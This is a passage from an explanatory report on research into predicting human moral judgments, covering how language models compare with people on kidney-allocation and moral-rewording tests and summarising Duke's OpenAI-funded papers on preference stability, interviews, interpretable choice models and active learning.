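| GPT-4o mini | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.99 | 0.64 | 1.18 |
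| Centaur | 0.99 | 0.61 | 1.25 |

People's average rating of the beard-cutting rose from -2.94 to 0.48, while GPT-4o mini's barely changed, from -3.90 to -3.82. People approved of a campaign to free wrongfully convicted prisoners (2.60) and disapproved of one to free rightfully convicted prisoners (-1.35). GPT-4o mini rated both campaigns at about 3.8. Both people and models received instructions saying that strange words were not mistakes, so there was no good reason for the models to treat "shave" as a typo.

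The result is strong evidence about those four models and supports the complaint about Delphi, but it is weaker evidence about language models in general. Llama's and Centaur's responses changed considerably more with the new wording than those of the two GPT models, which suggests that the failure isn't uniform, and all four are much less capable than the models of 2026.

Newer models do well on ordinary cases. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 matched the majority verdict of human annotators 88% to 89% of the time, while the annotators agreed with each other about 88% of the time. But the models and the annotators often gave different moral grounds for the same verdict. The study did not repeat the rewording test, so it does not test Schröder and colleagues' finding. Still, a model that reaches people's verdicts on different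 grounds will probably disagree with them when a case changes in a way that matters to only one set of grounds.

Size helps, but slowly. Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, gave 75 model configurations, with 0.27 billion to 1 trillion parameters, dilemmas from the Moral Machine, a huge online survey about whom a self-driving car should spare in a crash. The distance *D* between a model's preferences and people's shrank with the model's size *S* according to

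$$D \propto S^{-0.10}$$

A model ten times larger is about 21% closer to people's moral judgments, and halving the distance takes a model about a thousand times larger. Size accounted for only half of the variation between models. Models that reason at length before answering were closer to people's judgments, especially among smaller models.

*Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct comparison with Duke's work. It tested nine models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, on kidney choices that people had made in earlier studies. John Dickerson also worked on the Duke feedback experiment.

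On one set, the 28 comparisons from Freedman and colleagues' study, every model agreed with the human participants about the top two and bottom two profiles. For the profiles in between, many models gave drinking more weight than age, while people did the reverse. The two DeepSeek models chose the younger patient every time, although people sometimes chose the older one when the younger both drank heavily and had had cancer. On another set, the models matched people closely where over 90% of people agreed, but often went against the majority where people were divided, which are the cases OpenAI paid Duke to predict.

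The models' answers were also far too uniform. Across 14 scenarios, people picked the less popular patient 17.3% of the time, while the models for which Dickerson and colleagues report a figure did so between 0.2% and 6.2% of the time. Dickerson and colleagues compare a crowd with one model asked 60 times because a hospital would consult one model again and again, so patients would face that model's spread of answers, although a single person might be just as consistent. When the researchers let participants flip a coin, people often did and the models hardly ever did. Replacing the coin flip with "both patients are too similar" or "I need more information" made little difference.

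Extra training narrowed the gap. The researchers took 40 choices from each of 132 people, trained four smaller open models on 30 of each person's choices and tested them on the other 10. The best model, Qwen-3-14B, improved from 58% correct to 77%, where guessing would give 50%. With the coin flip as a third option, it improved from 45% to 66%. The models learned to flip coins, but more than 60% of their flips were in cases where the person had made a choice, and they missed over 75% of the cases where the person had flipped.

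A decision tree, a simple model that sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no questions, reached 78% accuracy on the same two-way choices when trained only on the same data. So on kidney cases with a few listed features, a 14-billion-parameter language model had no advantage over a small model that researchers could have built long before ChatGPT.

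## What the group published while the grant ran

Members of the Duke group thank OpenAI for financial support in five papers, all of which test or try to repair the method that the group brought to the grant:

- Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, used simulated people to test whether a computer should choose which question to ask next.
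- Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, put the same questions to the same people in up to ten sessions.
- Keswani and colleagues interviewed 20 members of the public for *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025).
- Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, built models meant to follow the rules that people actually use.
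- Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, ran a larger stability study and asked whether a changed answer is a change of mind.

The acknowledgments don't name a particular grant, but Making Moral AI is the only OpenAI award on Duke University's page for Sinnott-Armstrong. Duke also helped pay for all five papers, and Hoda Heidari of Carnegie Mellon lists separate US government funding in the last two.

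The group's other work from these years includes the book *Moral AI and How We Get There*, a 2023 study by Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong of how stable moral judgments are, and a 2024 chapter by Chan and others on whether responsibility should affect who gets a kidney. Shared authorship alone doesn't show that OpenAI paid for this work.

### Asking the same question again

The original kidney study asked each participant each question once and took the answer as that person's view. Boerstler and colleagues checked whether people would give the same answer on another day. They recruited participants online for up to ten sessions over two weeks, with 60 pairs of kidney patients in each session. Six of the pairs appeared in every session, and the researchers shuffled the patients' positions and the order of the features so that people would be less likely to recognize the repeats. The analysis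 covers 19 people in Study One and 52 in Study Two.

Three of the repeated pairs were easy and three were meant to be hard. In one hard pair from Study Two, patient A would gain 10 years of life, had one elderly dependent and had waited five years. Patient B would gain 20 years, had no dependents and had waited three years. The patients also differed in weight and in how many hours they could work afterward. Participants chose A 52.9% of the time.

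Boerstler and colleagues define stability as the share of times a person picks the patient they choose more often in a given pair, so it ranges from 50% to 100%. In Study Two, average stability was at least 99% for each easy pair but 85.8% to 87.9% for the hard ones. Only 5 of the 52 participants never changed their answer to any of the six pairs.

Carelessness doesn't seem to explain this. In Study Two, participants had to confirm each choice, and they changed it less than 2% of the time. They also took longer over answers that broke with their usual choice, averaging 13.7 seconds against 9.1 for the pair above. The number of differences between the patients doesn't explain much either, since one of the easy pairs differed on all five features. The best predictor was the gap between the two patients' total scores, which Boerstler and colleagues calculated by estimating how much weight each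 person gave to each feature. Stability fell as the gap narrowed (a correlation of 0.43).

They also fitted a separate model to each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. In Study Two, models from different sessions of the same person agreed 79.6% of the time, while models of different people agreed 73.4% of the time. This gap probably understates how much more people agree with themselves than with others. For a simulated participant who always followed one fixed rule, agreement was only 88.6%, so more than half of the disagreement between models of the same person could come from fitting each model to just 60 choices. The models of different people used all of each person's sessions, which probably raised their agreement.

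### The ceiling on accuracy

Instability limits how well any model can predict a person's next answer. Suppose someone who sees the same pair many times picks patient A with probability *s*, where *s* is at least one half, and that nothing in the data shows which way they will go on a given day. If a model predicts A with probability *q*, its expected accuracy is

$$qs + (1-q)(1-s)$$

Accuracy is highest when *q* is 1, meaning the model always predicts A, and it then equals *s*. If someone picks A on 86 of 100 occasions, roughly the average for the hard pairs, no model can predict their choices with more than 86% accuracy, however much data or computing power it has.

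A single earlier answer predicts this person's next answer even less accurately, because the two match only if both are A or both are B, which happens about 76% of the time (0.86² + 0.14²). A good model trained on many answers can therefore predict people better than their own previous answer does.

The limit on accuracy for a whole test depends on its mix of cases. Average stability across all the repeated pairs in Study Two was 93.1%, and models fitted to individual participants predicted their choices with about 89% accuracy. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the researchers picked the repeated pairs to be especially easy or hard. Still, the models may already have been fairly close to the limit, in which case better machine learning would not help much.

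The ceiling applies to predicting a person's next answer, which a moral GPS may not need to do. A model that always gives a surgeon's usual choice works as intended when it disagrees with an occasional answer caused by tiredness or mood, but it is out of date if the surgeon has changed their mind.

Boerstler and colleagues recommend repeating questions on different days when the stakes are high and the cases are likely to be close. They also suggest modeling indecision and asking people to explain their choices. Their samples were small and mostly American, and none of the participants had a personal stake in the decisions.

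### A change of mind or noise

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani and colleagues tried to separate the two explanations with a larger sample. They started with 1,410 people and analyzed the 404 who gave valid responses in at least three of five sessions. Each session had 60 comparisons of patients described by eight features, and six pairs appeared twice per session. On average, participants departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair.

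The researchers then split the participants at the median in two ways, by how stable their repeated answers were and by how well the models fitted to their different sessions agreed.

| Repeated answers | Fitted models | Participants | Pattern across sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Relied more and more on their most important feature |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | Did the same, but began with more features |
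| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Kept using many features, with little change |
| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Shifted the weights substantially between sessions |

Neural networks trained on each person's own choices had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the least stable group than for the most stable one. Part of that gap arises because inconsistent answers limit how accurate any model can be. But for the least stable group, error also tended to grow with time since training, and the trend was statistically significant for models trained on three of the four sessions tested. Random variation around a fixed view would not make error grow over time, so at least some of these people's preferences seem to have changed.

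The choices alone don't reveal why some people came to rely on one feature. They may have worked out what they cared about, or they may have been tired of reading about eight features at a time. Keswani and colleagues think a model should follow the change in the first case and ignore it in the second. Developers can give more weight to recent answers if the change is genuine, or use training methods that tolerate noise if it isn't. The wrong remedy would make things worse, so the researchers want to collect people's reasons as well as their choices.

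The study lasted only days, so it can't show how moral views change over longer periods. Most of the people who started it dropped out or failed the attention checks, and those who remained may have been more consistent than average.

### How people explain their choices

The interview study recorded reasons that a survey leaves out. Between January and July 2024, Keswani and colleagues interviewed 20 people in the United States online and asked them to imagine helping a hospital committee write rules for kidney allocation. Participants named features that should and shouldn't count, talked through three pairs of patients, and gave their views on using AI. The researchers tailored one pair to each participant and took the other two from the hard cases in the stability study.

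Nearly everyone brought up age without prompting, usually because younger patients have more life ahead of them. Most also considered life expectancy, time on the waiting list and dependents relevant. They disagreed about criminal records, obesity and past drinking or smoking, and most thought the number of hours a patient could work after the transplant should not count.

Even people who chose the same feature often had different reasons. Some thought time on the waiting list mattered because it showed urgency, others because it measured suffering, and others because it was fair to serve people in order. Some looked at past drinking to judge whether a patient would take care of a new kidney, while others wanted to hold the patient responsible for the damage. These differences matter for prediction because, if a heavy drinker has since recovered, people concerned about care of the new kidney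 might drop their objection, while those concerned with responsibility might keep it. Both groups would look the same in a survey that listed only past drinking.

Ten of the 20 participants used cutoffs or other rules that a simple weight can't capture. One saw little difference between one dependent and two, because "the suffering is enormous in both situations". Others counted dependents only if the patient or the children were young, so the weight of one feature depended on another.

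When the choice was hard, some people gave points to each patient and others relied on a single feature. Two participants who relied on a single feature chose different patients from the same pair, one by looking at years of life gained and the other at time on the waiting list. Most said that assigning weights to features described their thinking well, but they could only rank the weights, not put numbers on them.

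Four participants changed their minds about a feature during the interview. One had said that work hours shouldn't matter, then found that work hours were influencing the decision as a sign of the patient's quality of life. Six participants were unsure of their judgments, and some said that more information about the patients might change their answers.

This is a problem for any model that adds up fixed weights. The original kidney study was less exposed to it because it gave each feature only two values, which left no room for cutoffs, and also scored every profile directly. But once age or number of dependents can take many values, the researchers have to find out how each person uses the numbers.

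Keswani and colleagues propose modeling each person's judgments with both weights and decision rules, and adding short interviews to surveys. For policies that affect everyone, they suggest citizens' assemblies, in which a selected group discusses an issue and tries to reach agreement. The study is good evidence that people reason in these ways, but its 20 participants are too few to estimate reliably how common they are. Participants' explanations may also differ from what drove their choices.

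Thirteen participants thought AI could be useful in kidney allocation, for example by filtering patients according to rules set by people or by reducing human bias. Seventeen wanted caution and substantial human oversight. Their worries included errors, bias against marginalized groups and a lack of empathy. One participant liked the idea that "I can trust that computer's answer and not feel guilty". One risk of a moral GPS is that people might follow its advice just to avoid feeling responsible.

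### Models that follow people's rules

Cousins and colleagues turned these findings into a two-stage model. In the first stage, the model converts each feature into points using a rule learned from the person's choices. The rule might give the same number of points for any number of dependents above zero. In the second stage, the model adds up the points and compares the patients:

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \sigma\left(\sum_i h_i(a_i) - \sum_i h_i(b_i)\right)$$

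Here $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the patients' values for feature *i*, $h_i$ is the rule for that feature, and $\sigma$ is an S-shaped function that turns the difference in points into a probability. If $\sigma$ is the standard logistic function, this is the Bradley-Terry formula from the kidney study, where each patient's score rises exponentially with their points. If every $h_i$ is also a straight line, the model is ordinary logistic regression.

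The researchers prove that this form follows from a few assumptions about choice. One is that swapping the patients' positions makes no difference, and another is that how A compares with B and B with C determines how A compares with C. They also assume that the effects of changing two features separately determine the effect of changing both. A looser version lets some features alter how others count, so it can describe people who care about dependents only when the patient is young.

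The group tested the model on choices by 55 participants from the earlier stability study and by five simulated people. For each person, they trained it on 70% of the choices and used it to predict the rest.

| Model | Study One (15 people) | Study Two (40 people) | Simulated people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage model | 90% | 90% | 89% |
| Logistic regression | 90% | 89% | 85% |
| Bradley-Terry | 90% | 78% | 77% |
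| Random forest | 86% | 85% | 87% |
| Decision tree | 83% | 79% | 82% |

For real people, the two-stage model was at most one percentage point more accurate than logistic regression, which is negligible given how much accuracy varied. It did better on the simulated people, but the researchers had programmed them with the kinds of rules the model was designed to find.

The better argument for the model is that a person can read what it has learned. In the model for one participant, a patient's first dependent added far more points than the second, and years of life gained mattered only when the patient had no dependents. Logistic regression was nearly as accurate for this participant (76% against 78%) but did not show either pattern. Someone checking their own moral GPS could read the two-stage model and object to a rule they thought was wrong.

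Cousins and colleagues have not yet tested whether users understand or trust these models. They point out that people sometimes break the models' assumptions, for example when the order of the options affects their choices. A model that rules this out may describe how people would like to decide rather than how they do. That could suit the group's interest in idealized judgment, but it would make "faithful" a slightly odd word for the model.

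### Choosing the next question

More detailed models need more data, but nobody can answer every possible question. Study Two of the stability research, for example, had 5.76 million possible comparisons. Active learning is meant to save time by choosing each question based on what the model has yet to learn.

Keswani and colleagues tested two ways of choosing questions against random selection, with up to 50 questions per simulated person. One asks about the pair of options that the current model scores most nearly equal. The other, a Bayesian method, tracks many plausible models and picks the question whose answer would best distinguish between them. Both did better than random selection as long as the simulated person's preferences stayed the same.

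When preferences changed partway through, the result depended on how complicated the cases were. With five features, the Bayesian method usually recovered and did better than random questions within about 20 more questions. With ten features and a late or drastic change, both versions did no better than random questions, and sometimes worse, because they had chosen questions based on answers that no longer applied.

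Active learning also lost most of its advantage when the model was badly wrong about how the person decided, for instance when it added up weights but the person used cutoffs or information that the model lacked. The Bayesian method worked well when noise affected only the final choice, but had almost no advantage when the person's weights varied from question to question.

These were simulations, so they don't show how often active learning would fail with real people. But the stability studies give some reason to worry. Active learning tends to select close calls because they reveal the most about a person's weights, and people change their answers most often on those questions.

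The proposed remedies include giving less weight to early answers and allowing for interactions between features. Most require knowing in advance what kind of instability to expect. For a new subject, it would probably be safer to start with random questions, repeat some of them, and switch to active learning if the answers stay consistent.

### Law, business and a working tool

None of the five papers tests a legal or business decision, although OpenAI's grant was meant to cover both. Four use judgments about kidney patients, and the fifth, on active learning, uses abstract simulated choices with kidney allocation as its main example. Cousins and colleagues mention criminal sentencing as a field where people would want a model to reason as they do, but have no data on it. Boerstler and colleagues warn that stability might be very different for other kinds of moral choice.

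The papers don't describe a tool that any hospital, court or company uses. Cousins and colleagues released the code for their models, which other researchers can build on, but the code is far from a finished product. Duke University's entry for the grant doesn't list a final report, but this is only weak evidence that none exists, because the entry doesn't list any of the five papers either.

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Sinnott-Armstrong discloses that he founded and owns Patient Preference Predictors, Inc., a company whose name suggests a related product. Neither that disclosure nor his Duke page describes what the company does or connects it to OpenAI's funding.
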